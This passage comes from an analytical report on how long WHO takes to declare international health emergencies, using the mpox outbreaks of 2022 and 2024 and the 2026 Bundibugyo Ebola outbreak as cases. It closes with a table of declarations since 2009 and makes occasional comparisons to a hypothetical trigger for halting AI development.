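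Outside the committee, Annelies Wilder-Smith, a professor of emerging infectious diseases in London, said in June that the outbreak did not meet the criteria and that "it would be terrible if every single outbreak became PHEIC". Down To Earth's *Emergency Committee meeting indication enough of how serious the monkeypox outbreak is* (2022) also quotes her complaint that the system has no grades, only yes or no. The treaty leaves the meaning of "extraordinary" to judgement, and her position makes most sense as a reading of that word. But a virus that had turned up in 47 countries within weeks, often with no link to the places where it normally circulates, seems extraordinary on almost any reading. Lawrence Gostin, the global health lawyer, said in July that it was "crystal clear" that the outbreak met the criteria. The members in favour had the better case in July, and probably in June as well.

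### Whether a declaration would do harm

The opponents' more serious arguments were about the consequences of a declaration. It might increase stigma against gay and bisexual men, especially in countries where homosexuality is a crime. It might lead the general public to overestimate their risk and seek vaccines that people at high risk needed more. And it might achieve little, since WHO's earlier alerts had already prompted many northern countries to act, and a declaration would not provide the laboratories and surveillance that West and Central African countries lacked.

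Supporters expected a declaration to raise political commitment, release money and help poorer countries obtain vaccines. They accepted that stigma was a danger but thought governments should deal with it directly. They also saw a moral duty to use every available tool, because the people most affected belonged to the same community that AIDS had struck first.

The concern about vaccines had a factual basis. According to a WHO transcript, WHO official Tim Nguyen told reporters on 23 July that about 16.4 million doses of the main vaccine existed in bulk, of which only about one million were in vials or close to it. But delaying a declaration had not stopped countries from competing for doses. Cullinan reported that in June Gordon Dougan of the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, was already criticising some countries for rushing to buy scarce doses.

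Neither side had much evidence about stigma. WHO's report said that communities in some countries had reportedly indicated that minimising stigma would take new approaches, which a declaration could make harder to develop. But *Science* reported that many advocates for gay rights and sexual health wanted a declaration. Its anonymous sources said that support on the committee came mainly from specialists in mpox and LGBT health, and opposition from generalists in global health. If those accounts are accurate, the members who knew the affected community best were less worried about stigma. The accounts also suggest that a different choice of members could have reversed the majority.

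Opponents expected a declaration to do little good and a lot of harm, which could both be true if the public reacted more strongly than governments did. Stephen Morse, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, raised a broader version of their worry in Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak* (2022), warning that frequent declarations "can be desensitizing". WHO's COVID-19 and polio emergencies were both still in force at the time.

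The treaty does not make clear whether arguments about the effects of a declaration should count. Its definition of an emergency concerns the event itself, not how people will react to the label. But the Director-General must also consider "other relevant information", which could include almost anything. The committee has no separate stage for discussing consequences, so a member who thinks that the criteria are met but that declaring would do harm can register this only by opposing the declaration. The resulting count does not show how many members held that view and how many thought the criteria were not met.

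### Eleven to three, then nine to six

In June, 11 members opposed a declaration and three supported it. In July, nine opposed it and six supported it. Tedros disclosed these numbers, which come from the committee's informal round of the table (*tour de table*) rather than a vote. Neither of WHO's two reports contains them.

The committee takes no votes, and WHO described the results of its two meetings differently. The June report states that the committee "resolved by consensus" against a declaration, although "a few" members had differing views. The July report states that the members could not reach consensus. WHO therefore treated a majority of 11 to 3 as consensus but not one of 9 to 6, and neither report explains how large a majority must be to count as consensus.

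The committee's lack of consensus in July let Tedros decide. He called the result "very, very close" and told reporters he had to act as a "tie-breaker". Mike Ryan argued that Tedros was not going against the committee, because it had not reached a finding. WHO also objected to a *Science* headline that said he had "rejected" the committee's advice, and the magazine changed it after WHO said the committee had given none.

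Nine to six is not a tie, and the description looks like a way to avoid saying that he had overruled a majority. Legally he did not need it. The committee's views are one of the five considerations in Article 12, and he went through the other four as well:

- Information from countries showed rapid spread to places that had not seen the virus before.
- The criteria for an emergency were met. (The treaty's second item is actually the flow chart in Annex 2, which he did not mention.)
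- The scientific evidence was insufficient and left many unknowns.
- There was a clear risk of further international spread, though the risk to international traffic was low.

Nearly all of this had been true on 25 June, when the Director-General accepted the committee's advice. The risk rating was the same, and so were most of the unknowns. Since then, cases had grown fivefold and support on the committee had risen from 3 of 14 members to 6 of 15. His decisions are consistent with deferring to a large majority and feeling free to depart from a narrow one, although the growth in cases could also explain them.

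If the Director-General had declared without the committee's agreement on 25 June, confirmation would have taken 49 days instead of 77. The extra 28 days came from his choice to defer to the committee, which the treaty allowed but did not require.

### Later assessments

Many experts welcomed the decision, and several thought that it should have come in June. Boghuma Titanji, a virologist at Emory University, said that declaring an emergency would also have been right a month earlier. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO declaring the global monkeypox outbreak a public health emergency*, Hugh Adler of the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine admitted that he had wrongly expected the outbreak to end on its own. Think Global Health's *Monkeypox outbreak and WHO's existential crisis* argued that WHO's hesitancy had helped the virus to spread.

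That last charge is hard to prove. In *What does it mean to declare monkeypox a PHEIC?* (Burki, 2022), Gostin calls the effect of a declaration "largely symbolic", and Clare Wenham of the London School of Economics says there is very little evidence on what declarations do. She wanted a study that tracked government policies before and after one. The United States declared its own emergency in early August, less than two weeks after WHO, but by then it had more than 6,600 cases, and New York, California and Illinois had already acted.

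The course of the outbreak does not settle the question either. Burki gives over 26,000 confirmed cases by 4 August, which implies that the doubling time had lengthened to about 17 days. The epidemic peaked that month, according to the review *Mpox and Lessons Learned in the Light of the Recent Outbreak*. The slowdown came very soon after the declaration, and Ryan had said that the vaccine could take up to three weeks to have its full effect, so doses that governments ordered in response to WHO can hardly explain the first part of the slowdown. By 18 April 2023, 110 countries had reported 87,039 cases and 120 deaths (Lewis, Kuppalli and colleagues, 2023, *Emergency committee recommendations on mpox*). Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023, this time on the committee's advice.

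Committee members who supported the declaration had hoped it would make access to vaccines fairer, but Zhang and Guo (2025) conclude in *To tier or not to tier* that it did not.

Wenham told *Science* that the committee's failure to agree when the legal criteria were clearly met showed how inconsistent the process was, and that governments needed to trust it to work the same way each time. But she and Eccleston-Turner also saw merit in Tedros's decision to override the committee. Their 2022 paper *Monkeypox as a PHEIC*, as quoted in VaccineNation's *Emerging emergencies require top authority*, describes WHO as a "politically engaged actor" and the decision as showing a commitment to protecting marginalised groups from technical bodies. These judgements are compatible, because a Director-General who can overrule experts makes the process faster when he is willing to act, but also harder to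 predict.

African experts complained instead that WHO had started the process too late. Chatham House's *The global response to the mpox outbreak in Africa* (2024) notes that the 2022 declaration came only after cases surged in richer countries, although African countries had already reported higher numbers. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *'Their Lives Are Worth More Than Ours'* thought earlier action could have helped control the disease in Africa. Nigeria had been reporting cases since September 2017, and Morse suggested that the 2022 epidemic might be a spillover from that outbreak. If so, the warning signs appeared nearly five years before the declaration, and the 77 days cover only the period after the virus reached Europe.

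## The wait before a committee is called: mpox in 2023 and 2024

Tedros declared a second mpox emergency on 14 August 2024, the same day its Emergency Committee first met. Deliberation therefore took zero days, compared with 30 days in 2022, when the committee had split. But WHO had published a warning about the outbreak almost nine months earlier, so the entire wait came before the committee met.

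### From a national surge to a new strain

The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared a national mpox outbreak in December 2022, according to WHO's *Mpox* (2024). WHO's *Mpox (monkeypox)* (2023), a public notice dated 23 November 2023, reported 12,569 suspected cases and 581 deaths for the year to 12 November, twice the previous annual record.

The notice also reported that doctors had documented sexual transmission of clade I, the more dangerous Central African branch of the virus, for the first time. The virus had reached the capital, Kinshasa, and South Kivu, an eastern province that borders Rwanda and Burundi. South Kivu's first confirmed patient, a young trader, fell ill on 26 September. By 22 November the province had 34 confirmed cases, 20 of them in sex workers, and no deaths. WHO wrote that the risk of spread to neighbouring countries and worldwide "appears to be significant".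 In December a senior official said WHO was "very worried" (Reuters' *WHO very worried about spread of mpox in DRC* (2023)).

Nobody yet knew that the South Kivu outbreak involved a new strain. Masirika, Udahemuka and colleagues published the first evidence on 14 March 2024 in *Ongoing mpox outbreak in Kamituga, South Kivu province, associated with monkeypox virus*. They had sequenced virus in January samples from patients in the mining town of Kamituga and found a previously unknown branch of clade I. It lacked the stretch of DNA that a common American test uses to recognise clade I, so the test would probably fail to identify it.

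In *Sustained human outbreak of a new MPXV clade I lineage*, published on 13 June, Vakaniaki, Kacita and colleagues (2024) named the branch clade Ib and showed that it was passing from person to person. A human enzyme leaves characteristic mutations in the virus's DNA, and five of the nine mutations in the Kamituga samples were of this type. If the virus had been evolving in animals, the expected number would have been below one. The team estimated that the strain had begun spreading around mid-September 2023. They had no evidence yet that it had left the area but warned that people often travelled from Kamituga to the city of Bukavu and on to Rwanda and Burundi.

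The virus did cross those borders. WHO's *Multi-country outbreak of mpox* (2024) records that Rwanda notified WHO of its first two cases on 24 July and that Burundi confirmed three the next day. Kenya confirmed a case on 29 July in a truck driver who had travelled from Uganda. Uganda had found two cases by 2 August.

### The last three weeks

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Rwanda notifies WHO of its first cases |
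| 4 August | Tedros says he is considering a committee |
| 7 August | Tedros says he has decided to convene one |
| 10 August | WHO announces the meeting date |
| 13 August | Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, declares a continental emergency |
| 14 August | The committee meets and Tedros declares an international emergency |
| 19 August | Tedros issues temporary recommendations |

Tedros raised the possibility of convening an emergency committee on 4 August, in a post quoted in AFP's *WHO chief mulls calling emergency committee on mpox* (2024). On 7 August, 14 days after Rwanda's notification, he said "I have decided to convene", according to WHO (2024), though some reports describe him as still consulting that day. The committee met seven days later, on 14 August.

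The meeting was due to start at noon in Geneva. WHO's notice informing governments of the determination was timed at 18:42 (WHO, 2024), so the experts' discussion and the Director-General's decision together took less than seven hours.

The recommendations took another five days, although Maria Van Kerkhove of WHO had expected them in "the next day or two". This did not delay the declaration. But if an AI trigger left the terms of a halt to be written after confirmation, drafting them would further delay the halt.

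### Choosing a starting date

The convening lag runs from the first alert, so it depends on what counts as the event. At least three dates are defensible:

| Starting date | What happened | Days to first meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2023 | WHO publishes its notice on the surge and the South Kivu outbreak | 265 |
| 14 March 2024 | Researchers publish the new strain | 153 |
| 24 July 2024 | Rwanda notifies WHO of its first cases | 21 |

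The longest figure is more than 12 times the shortest. Using accurate dates, someone could cite three weeks to argue that WHO acted quickly, or almost nine months to argue that it acted slowly.

The July date has some support in the wording of the declaration, which covered the upsurge in the DRC "and a growing number of countries in Africa". But it measures the wait from when the virus crossed a border, and the treaty requires only a risk that it will. The March date fits WHO's statement that the new strain was one of the main reasons for the declaration, but by then WHO had known about the outbreak, though not the strain, for months.

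The November date best fits the definition of a first alert, because WHO itself circulated a report that covered both the national surge and the South Kivu outbreak. If anything, it is slightly late, since WHO must have received the information before publishing it. Counting from the DRC's own declaration in December 2022 would give a lag of about 600 days, but the South Kivu outbreak had not begun then, and WHO's previous mpox emergency did not end until May 2023.

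Some of the 265 days were unavoidable. A committee that met in November 2023 would have seen a small outbreak in South Kivu with no deaths and a much larger surge elsewhere in the country. Vakaniaki and colleagues later attributed that surge mostly to repeated infections from animals rather than to one outbreak spreading between people. The committee might well have advised against a declaration.

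By mid-June 2024 this defence no longer worked. Researchers had shown sustained human transmission of a dangerous clade among people who regularly crossed borders, and WHO rated the risk within the DRC as high. The committee met 61 days after WHO published that rating, and those two months are the hardest part of the wait to justify.

An AI trigger would need a rule on when the deadline for confirming it starts to run. A developer's first internal test result, an outside researcher's publication and a formal notification could also be months apart, and a deadline that ran only from the notification would not limit the delay before it.

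### Slow growth without a turning point

National figures suggest one reason why no particular day seemed to demand a meeting. Dividing the DRC's reported cases, most of them suspected rather than confirmed, by the length of each period gives the following averages:

| Period | Reported cases per day |
|---|---|
| 1 January to 12 November 2023 | 40 |
| 13 November to 31 December 2023 | 42 |
| 1 January to 26 May 2024 | 53 |
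| 27 May to 14 August 2024 | 97 |

The last row uses the total of 15,600 cases from *WHO Director-General declares mpox outbreak a public health emergency of international concern* (2024), a WHO news release republished by PAHO, its office for the Americas. The daily average doubled roughly every six months between the end of 2023 and the summer of 2024. The rise may have steepened at the end. Health Policy Watch's *In Historic Step* (2024) reported more than 2,500 new cases across about five African countries in the week before Africa CDC's declaration, although a batch of late reports could also explain that number.

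The new strain was probably growing faster than the national total. Vakaniaki and colleagues estimated from its genomes that it was doubling every 23 days, but their range of uncertainty included no growth. At that rate, cases would double about 11.5 times in 265 days, growing roughly 3,000-fold. South Kivu's 34 confirmed cases would have become about 100,000, more than six times the suspected cases the whole country reported in 2024 up to the declaration. An early doubling time is a poor guide to growth over nine months, though it can be a reasonable one over a week's delay.

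### Why nobody called the committee sooner

The DRC and its neighbours could report cases and scientists could publish warnings, but only Tedros could call a committee meeting. WHO's staff could recommend one. If they followed the practice Dolea described in 2023, of considering a referral in every rapid risk assessment, the question of calling a meeting should have come up well before August 2024.

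Tedros said he acted on 7 August because mpox had spread outside the DRC and could spread further. This suggests that WHO was waiting for the virus to cross a border, much as Mike Ryan had looked for local spread abroad in January 2020. That is the best-supported explanation for the delay, but it doesn't excuse the delay, because WHO had called the risk of international spread significant the previous November.

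WHO may also have seen less need for a committee because it already had formal advice in force. In August 2023, three months after ending the first mpox emergency, Tedros issued standing recommendations, a longer-lasting type of advice that does not require an emergency.

The evidence was also poor. In 2023 laboratories tested only 9% of the DRC's suspected cases, and WHO's global surveillance data excluded the untested ones. Those data showed 2,999 cases in the DRC from January 2022 to June 2024, the tenth-highest total in the world, just behind Germany's. Yet the DRC had reported more than four times as many suspected cases in less than 11 months of 2023. The global totals left out most of the epidemic because it was happening where there were few laboratories.

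### Two bodies judge the same outbreak

On 13 August, Africa CDC declared its first "public health emergency of continental security". According to Chatham House, the African Union gave the agency this power in 2022, after African countries had struggled to obtain vaccines during COVID-19. Think Global Health reported that the agency's head, Jean Kaseya, told journalists on 8 August, "We don't want to be abandoned again".

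As at WHO, the head of the agency consulted experts and then decided. Kaseya also consulted African leaders. Sixteen experts met on 12 August and unanimously recommended a declaration, according to CIDRAP's *Africa CDC declares public health emergency for mpox*.

| | Africa CDC | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Head says he is considering action | 8 August | 4 August |
| Experts meet | 12 August | 14 August |
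| Declaration | 13 August | 14 August |
| Days from statement to declaration | 5 | 10 |

Africa CDC took half as long as WHO to declare an emergency after its head first raised the possibility in public, but he did so four days later than Tedros. Neither agency began the process until the virus had reached new countries. Giving a second body the power to declare an emergency therefore brought the first declaration forward by only one day.

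Africa CDC's experts supported declaring an emergency even though their data were incomplete. Their chair, Salim Abdool Karim, said that they had only a partial picture and that doctors were diagnosing more than half of the cases without a laboratory test. The experts cited accelerating case numbers, a fatality rate of 3% to 4% and spread to new countries. In January 2020, by contrast, WHO's committee had responded to incomplete information by asking for more.

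Chatham House asked why WHO acted only after Africa CDC had. The order of the declarations is weak evidence that Africa CDC's prompted WHO's, because Tedros had announced his committee the day before Kaseya's briefing. Two days before Africa CDC's experts met, WHO's *First meeting of International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2024) set the date for the committee's meeting.

The two agencies reached the same conclusion, so the episode does not show what governments would do if the agencies disagreed. They could plausibly do so. Lawrence Gostin told Think Global Health that there had been some tension between Geneva and African states over regional declarations. In 2022, critics accused WHO of lobbying against more autonomy for Africa CDC, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Mpox declaration marks a key shift in power for Africa* (2024).

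### The charge of neglect and WHO's answer

Placide Mbala, a Congolese epidemiologist who helped name clade Ib, told *Science* in August 2024, "We warned everyone about it." Dimie Ogoina, a Nigerian physician, told the *Mail & Guardian* that the 2022 epidemic had happened largely because the world ignored Nigeria's outbreak of 2017 to 2019. Ogoina chaired WHO's 2024 committee and repeated the charge of neglect in WHO's announcement of the emergency.

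Chatham House also objected to WHO's decision to end the first mpox emergency in May 2023 while African case numbers were still high. WHO cited a sustained decline in global cases. Both can be true, since the global figures left out most of the DRC's cases.

WHO says it was already responding to the outbreak. It had published warnings in November 2023 and June 2024, and footage released by WHO (2024) shows that its staff were visiting affected villages in the DRC by April 2024. In late June, Rosamund Lewis, its technical lead for mpox, said there was a "critical need" to address the surge (Reuters' *WHO, scientists warn on mpox strain in Congo* (2024)). In August, WHO raised its internal emergency grade and released $1.45 million of the $15 million it said the response initially needed.

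This record is good evidence that WHO did not ignore the outbreak, but weaker evidence that it acted in time. WHO warned early, but the money and the main step on vaccines came in August. On 7 August, a week before declaring an emergency, Tedros announced that he had started the process for listing two vaccines for emergency use, which would allow UNICEF and Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, to buy them for poorer countries. He evidently did not need a declaration to start that process, and WHO had been reporting the DRC's lack of vaccines since at least June.

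## Declaring first and consulting afterwards: Ebola in 2026

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an international emergency over Ebola, two days before the Emergency Committee first met, so the deliberation time was minus two days. The confirmation time, counted from the first report to WHO, was 12 days, compared with 30 for COVID-19 and 77 for mpox in 2022.

The outbreak was centred on Ituri, a north-eastern province of the DRC with an armed conflict and a large mining industry. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire species behind most earlier Congolese outbreaks. It had killed roughly 30% to 50% of patients in its two previous outbreaks, according to WHO (2026), and no licensed vaccine or treatment for it existed.

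### Two days out of 23

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 April | The first known patient, a health worker, falls ill |
| 5 May | WHO receives an alert about an unknown, often fatal illness |
| 13 May | A response team investigates in Ituri |
| 15 May | Laboratories confirm the virus in the DRC and in a patient in Kampala, Uganda's capital |
| 16 May | Uganda confirms a second case in Kampala |
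| 17 May | Tedros declares an international emergency |
| 18 May | Africa CDC declares a continental emergency |
| 19 May | The committee meets and agrees with Tedros |
| 22 May | Tedros issues temporary recommendations |

WHO's outbreak notice dates the determination to 16 May, but WHO published its statement on 17 May. Tedros probably decided overnight, since he said he made the declaration "early on Sunday".

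The decision was much faster than the detection:

```
first known illness to alert       24 April to 5 May   11 days
alert to laboratory confirmation   5 to 15 May         10 days
confirmation to declaration        15 to 17 May         2 days
```

WHO's notice reports a "critical four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation, but the dates in the same sentence, 25 April and 14 May, are only 19 days apart, and those it gives elsewhere are three weeks apart. The real gap was probably longer than four weeks, because the first known patient is unlikely to have been the first case. In *WHO*, a report for Health Policy Watch, Anderson (2026) quotes Anaïs Legand, a WHO specialist in dangerous viruses, who thought the outbreak had started "probably a couple of months ago".

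Much of the delay came from testing for the wrong virus. The provincial laboratory in Bunia, Ituri's capital, tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola kit designed for the Zaire species, and all were negative. Only the national laboratory in Kinshasa, 1,700 kilometres away, could identify Bundibugyo virus. Early symptoms also resemble those of malaria and typhoid, and the fighting had displaced health workers.

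US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". News Central TV's *Rubio Slams WHO Over Late Ebola Response* reports that a State Department official put the delay at ten days and argued that the United States could have been two weeks into its response instead of four days. The ten-day figure is correct. But two weeks before Rubio spoke was 5 May, the day WHO received the alert, so the official's comparison assumes that WHO could have confirmed the outbreak that same day.

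Tedros replied that WHO supports national authorities and does not replace them. That describes its role fairly, but WHO knew on 5 May that four health workers had died within four days, and the in-depth investigation came eight days later. Conflict may explain some of that delay, and a faster route to a declaration would not have shortened it.

### Eight confirmed cases

Tedros declared the emergency on very little laboratory evidence. WHO listed eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri, along with the two confirmed cases in Kampala, one of them fatal. It argued that these numbers pointed to "a potentially much larger outbreak" for several reasons:

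- Eight of the first 13 samples from various areas had tested positive.
- The two patients in Kampala had both travelled from the DRC but had no apparent link to each other.
- Reports of suspected cases were rising, and clusters of unexplained deaths had appeared across Ituri.
- At least four health workers had died with symptoms that suggested a viral haemorrhagic fever.

The first of these reasons allows a rough calculation, which WHO did not publish:

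```
share of samples positive        = 8 / 13       = 62%
applied to all suspected cases   = 0.62 x 246   = about 150 infections
```

With only 13 samples, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 82%, which would mean about 90 to 200 infections. Health workers may also have first sampled the patients most likely to be infected, which would make the estimate too high. Even so, the estimate is many times the confirmed count, and it leaves out anyone health workers had not yet found.

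The Kampala cases independently support the same conclusion. If only a few people in Ituri had been infected, two of them would have been unlikely to turn up separately in another country's capital within 24 hours.

The counts rose quickly once health workers knew what to look for:

| Date | Suspected cases | Suspected deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 246 | 80 | WHO |
| 17 May | 336 | 88 | Africa CDC |
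| 18 May | 395 | 106 | Africa CDC |
| 20 May | almost 600 | 139 | WHO |

The figures for 17 May come from IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026), a statement by a secretariat that promotes faster development of vaccines, tests and treatments. Those for 18 May come from Xinhua's *Africa CDC Declares Ebola Outbreak Public Health Emergency Of Continental Security*. By 20 May laboratories had also confirmed 51 cases in the DRC, according to WHO (2026). The virus takes between two days and three weeks to cause symptoms, so most of this four-day rise must reflect better searching for cases that already existed when Tedros made his decision, as he had inferred.

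The committee had waited in January 2020 because of uncertainty, but Tedros took uncertainty as a reason to act in May 2026. His was an easier kind, though. The experts in 2020 did not know how severe the new disease was or how easily it spread, whereas doctors in 2026 already knew that Bundibugyo virus was deadly and how it passed between people. The main unknown was the number of infections, and nearly every clue suggested that the official count was too low.

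Earlier outbreaks were a weaker argument for delay than they seem. The previous Bundibugyo outbreak, in 2012, ended after 59 cases, and the DRC had contained a different Ebola outbreak in late 2025 at 64 cases. But by the time laboratories identified the virus in 2026, there were already more suspected cases than in both earlier outbreaks combined, and the virus had crossed a border.

### A false positive in Kinshasa

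WHO's original statement also reported a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa, the DRC's capital, in someone who had returned from Ituri. The national laboratory's confirmatory test was negative. WHO corrected the text the same day and added an editor's note showing the old and new wording.

The mistake still spread. Semafor's *Ebola outbreak declared a global health emergency* named Kinshasa as one of two capitals with cases. The Independent Panel, which had reviewed the COVID-19 response, had to update its statement at 13:30 that day.

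Waiting another day would probably have avoided the error, but the error did not affect the decision. Kinshasa is in the DRC, so a case there was not evidence of international spread, which the two Kampala cases had already established. An AI trigger that depended on a single test result would not have this margin for error.

The false negatives in Bunia did far more damage than the false positive in Kinshasa because they hid the outbreak at its source. The false positive misled readers for part of a day.

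### The governments' agreement

Tedros used the agreement route in Article 12. He consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda, and both accepted his view. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), a legal commentary, stresses that the declaration was therefore not unilateral.

The talks can hardly have taken more than two days, because Uganda confirmed its first case on 15 May. WHO was still following up with both countries on their official notifications of the outbreak when it published its notice, so it made the declaration before that process was finished.

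Hardly anyone seems to have expected WHO to declare an emergency before consulting a committee. Decoster (2026), in the health policy newsletter *IHP news 880*, quotes a Health Policy Watch report of a WHO briefing on hantavirus on 15 May. The report called convening a committee "a required step" before any declaration. Two days later Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola without first convening one.

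Some observers credited the 2024 amendments. Helen Clark, the Panel's co-chair, told AFP that "the new international health regulations are working", according to Oman Observer's *Ebola, hantavirus show world's risk preparedness lagging* (2026). The amendments may have changed attitudes, but the original 2005 text already allowed the same route. Tedros could have used it for any earlier emergency in which the affected states agreed.

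The weakest part of the legal case for declaring first is that the Director-General did not have the committee's advice, which is one of the five considerations in Article 12. WHO's statement listed, "inter alia" (among other things), the information from the two governments, the scientific evidence and the assessment of risk. It did not mention the committee's advice or the decision instrument. Article 12 is probably best read as requiring him to consider the committee's advice only if he has it, because otherwise the agreement route would have little purpose.

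### What the committee still did

The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the epidemic was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. This is only weak evidence that Tedros was right, because he had already announced the emergency and members who disagreed would have had to contradict him publicly in the middle of an Ebola outbreak. The committee was also not much of a check on his decision. Its chair, Lucille Blumberg, said at the briefing on 20 May that "our prime aim was to support the decision" and to decide whether the event was an emergency.

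The committee's advice to governments probably mattered more. Tedros had published detailed interim advice with the declaration, so governments had instructions from the first day. In 2024 they had waited five days for formal recommendations on mpox. On 22 May, after the committee had met, WHO issued more specific recommendations. It warned that the common GeneXpert testing machine cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, called for security corridors so that health workers could reach patients, and asked affected countries to report cases daily.

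Declaring first saved at least two days, since Tedros could otherwise have declared on 19 May. It may have saved more, because the committee took seven days to meet after he decided to convene it in 2024, and nine days after he announced its first meeting in 2022. At that pace, the 2026 declaration would have come between 24 and 26 May. He also avoided the risk that a divided committee would ask for more information, which had delayed the declaration by eight days in 2020 and 30 days in 2022.

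### If a government had objected

If Tedros had opened talks on 16 May and one of the two governments had refused to agree, the 48 hours allowed for them would have ended on 18 May. The committee would then have had to meet before he could decide.

| | Declaration | Confirmation time |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments agree (what happened) | 17 May | 12 days |
| One objects; committee already on call | 19 May | 14 days |
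| One objects; committee called only after the talks fail | 25 to 27 May | 20 to 22 days |

The last row uses the seven and nine days the committee needed in 2024 and 2022. Article 12 does not prevent the Director-General from preparing a meeting while the talks continue, so a well-organised WHO could limit the delay from an objection to about two days. But the treaty does not require this preparation, and a committee that heard a government argue against a declaration might also ask for a second meeting.

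An objecting government could do more harm by withholding evidence. Every case confirmation that WHO cited on 17 May came from a Congolese or Ugandan laboratory. The amended treaty text published by the European Commission says that WHO "should" share what it knows with other states if a state refuses WHO's help in assessing an outbreak and the risk is large enough. The old text said "may". Otherwise, much of what governments report to WHO stays confidential until a determination, so a delay can also keep other countries uninformed.

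The agreement route also becomes harder to use as an outbreak spreads. In May 2026 Tedros needed only two governments to agree. In July 2022, 75 countries and territories were reporting mpox cases, and in an outbreak that widespread a single refusal could force a committee review.

The DRC and Uganda had good reasons to agree. Both had announced their outbreaks on 15 May, so a declaration would not expose anything they had hidden, and the DRC needed outside help. Uganda's president postponed the annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw two million people. A government whose leading AI company faced a binding halt would have much more to lose.

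### Africa CDC one day later

Africa CDC issued its own warning of regional spread on 15 May, according to its *Ebola Response* (2026). It followed the usual order, consulting its expert group before declaring a continental emergency on 18 May. It also consulted the head of the African Union Commission, South Africa's president and the countries affected or at risk.

In 2024 Africa CDC declared an emergency over mpox one day before WHO. This time it declared a day later than WHO, which gained that day by not consulting experts first. Africa CDC finished its consultation within three days of laboratory confirmation, which suggests that consulting experts need not slow a decision much if an agency can assemble them quickly.

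### Praise and criticism

Most of the published comment on the decision itself was favourable. In *Statement by Helen Clark, Co-Chair of the Independent Panel*, Clark commended Tedros for acting urgently, before a committee met. Völkerrechtsblog praised the declaration's speed and legal grounding. Tedros told the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, "I did not do this lightly", according to EMJ's *79th WHA*.

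Critics focused on what happened before and after the declaration. Matthew Kavanagh, a global health policy specialist at Georgetown University quoted by Decoster, said that false negatives had "lost weeks of response time" and that cuts to WHO and American aid had gutted disease surveillance. Tedros thought it was too early to blame funding, because the laboratory had used the wrong kind of test and had not run out of supplies. Both could be right, since a better-funded system might have had the right tests closer to Ituri.

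Governments also ignored WHO's advice on travel. In the declaration, WHO told all countries not to close their borders, but by the next day the United States had banned entry from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan for 30 days. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days. Völkerrechtsblog argues that such blanket restrictions discourage governments from reporting outbreaks openly. They could also discourage the next affected government from agreeing to a fast declaration. But the United States had just identified an American patient, so it might have imposed its ban even without the declaration.

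### The epidemic since May

By 17 November the outbreak had grown to 11,613 confirmed cases in eight provinces of the DRC, 5,678 of them fatal, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases, but none since 6 November. A week after the 17 November count, the DRC's totals had passed 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

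Tedros was therefore right that the event was an emergency, and it would have been wrong to wait for a few hundred confirmed cases. He deserves credit mainly because the evidence available in May already supported him, so his decision would have been defensible even if the outbreak had ended in June.

Whether the early declaration slowed the epidemic is much less clear. A rough calculation gives an upper limit on what the saved days could have been worth:

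```
51 confirmed (20 May) to 11,613 (17 November)   = 228-fold in 181 days
average doubling time                           = 181 / log2(228) = 23 days
growth in 2 days                                = 2^(2/23) = 1.06-fold
growth in 9 days                                = 2^(9/23) = 1.31-fold
```

Declaring first would thus have prevented growth of between 6% and 31% if a declaration could have stopped the spread at once, which it could not. The true figure is probably lower still, because laboratories had found only a fraction of the cases by 20 May. Starting from the 600 suspected cases instead gives a doubling time of about 42 days. But growth may have been faster than average in the first weeks.

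Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) found that major donors, including the United States, Britain and Germany, quickly pledged financial support. But Africa CDC alleged on 28 May that the pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million within a week. The declaration also began the countdown for the 100 Days Mission, an international goal of having tests, a first treatment and vaccines ready within 100 days of a declared pandemic threat. That period ended on 25 August, and in late November the committee was still calling for faster trials of candidate vaccines and treatments.

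Uganda did much better than the DRC. According to WHO, the committee praised Uganda at its August meeting for controlling the virus quickly, with no new cases since 16 July. Uganda had begun sending out response teams and screening travellers as soon as it confirmed its first cases, so the declaration explains little of its success. WHO called insecurity the greatest obstacle in the DRC. Of the 720 deaths reported there in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 occurred outside treatment centres, often because patients had never reached care.

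The process slowed after the committee's first meeting. The committee met again on 18 August and 17 November, each time 91 days after its previous meeting, even though in August it called the epidemic's rapid growth "of grave concern". Tedros confirmed each time that the emergency continued. The updated recommendations took six days to appear after the August meeting and eight after the November one, compared with three days in May.

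## Time from first alert to declaration since 2009

WHO has declared nine international emergencies since 2009. The median declaration came two days after the Emergency Committee first met, but about ten weeks after the first alert. The three intervals below are in days, and the meeting count includes any meeting that ended on the day of the declaration.

| Emergency | First alert | First meeting | Meetings before declaration | Declaration | Convening lag | Deliberation time | Confirmation time |
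|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 Apr 2009 | 25 Apr 2009 | 1 | 25 Apr 2009 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Polio | no clear date | 28 Apr 2014 | 1 | 5 May 2014 | unknown | 7 | unknown |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 Mar 2014 | 6 Aug 2014 | 1 | 8 Aug 2014 | 136 | 2 | 138 |
| Zika | about 1 Dec 2015 | 1 Feb 2016 | 1 | 1 Feb 2016 | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| Ebola, DRC | 1 Aug 2018 | 17 Oct 2018 | 4 | 17 Jul 2019 | 77 | 273 | 350 |
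| COVID-19 | 31 Dec 2019 | 22 Jan 2020 | 2 | 30 Jan 2020 | 22 | 8 | 30 |
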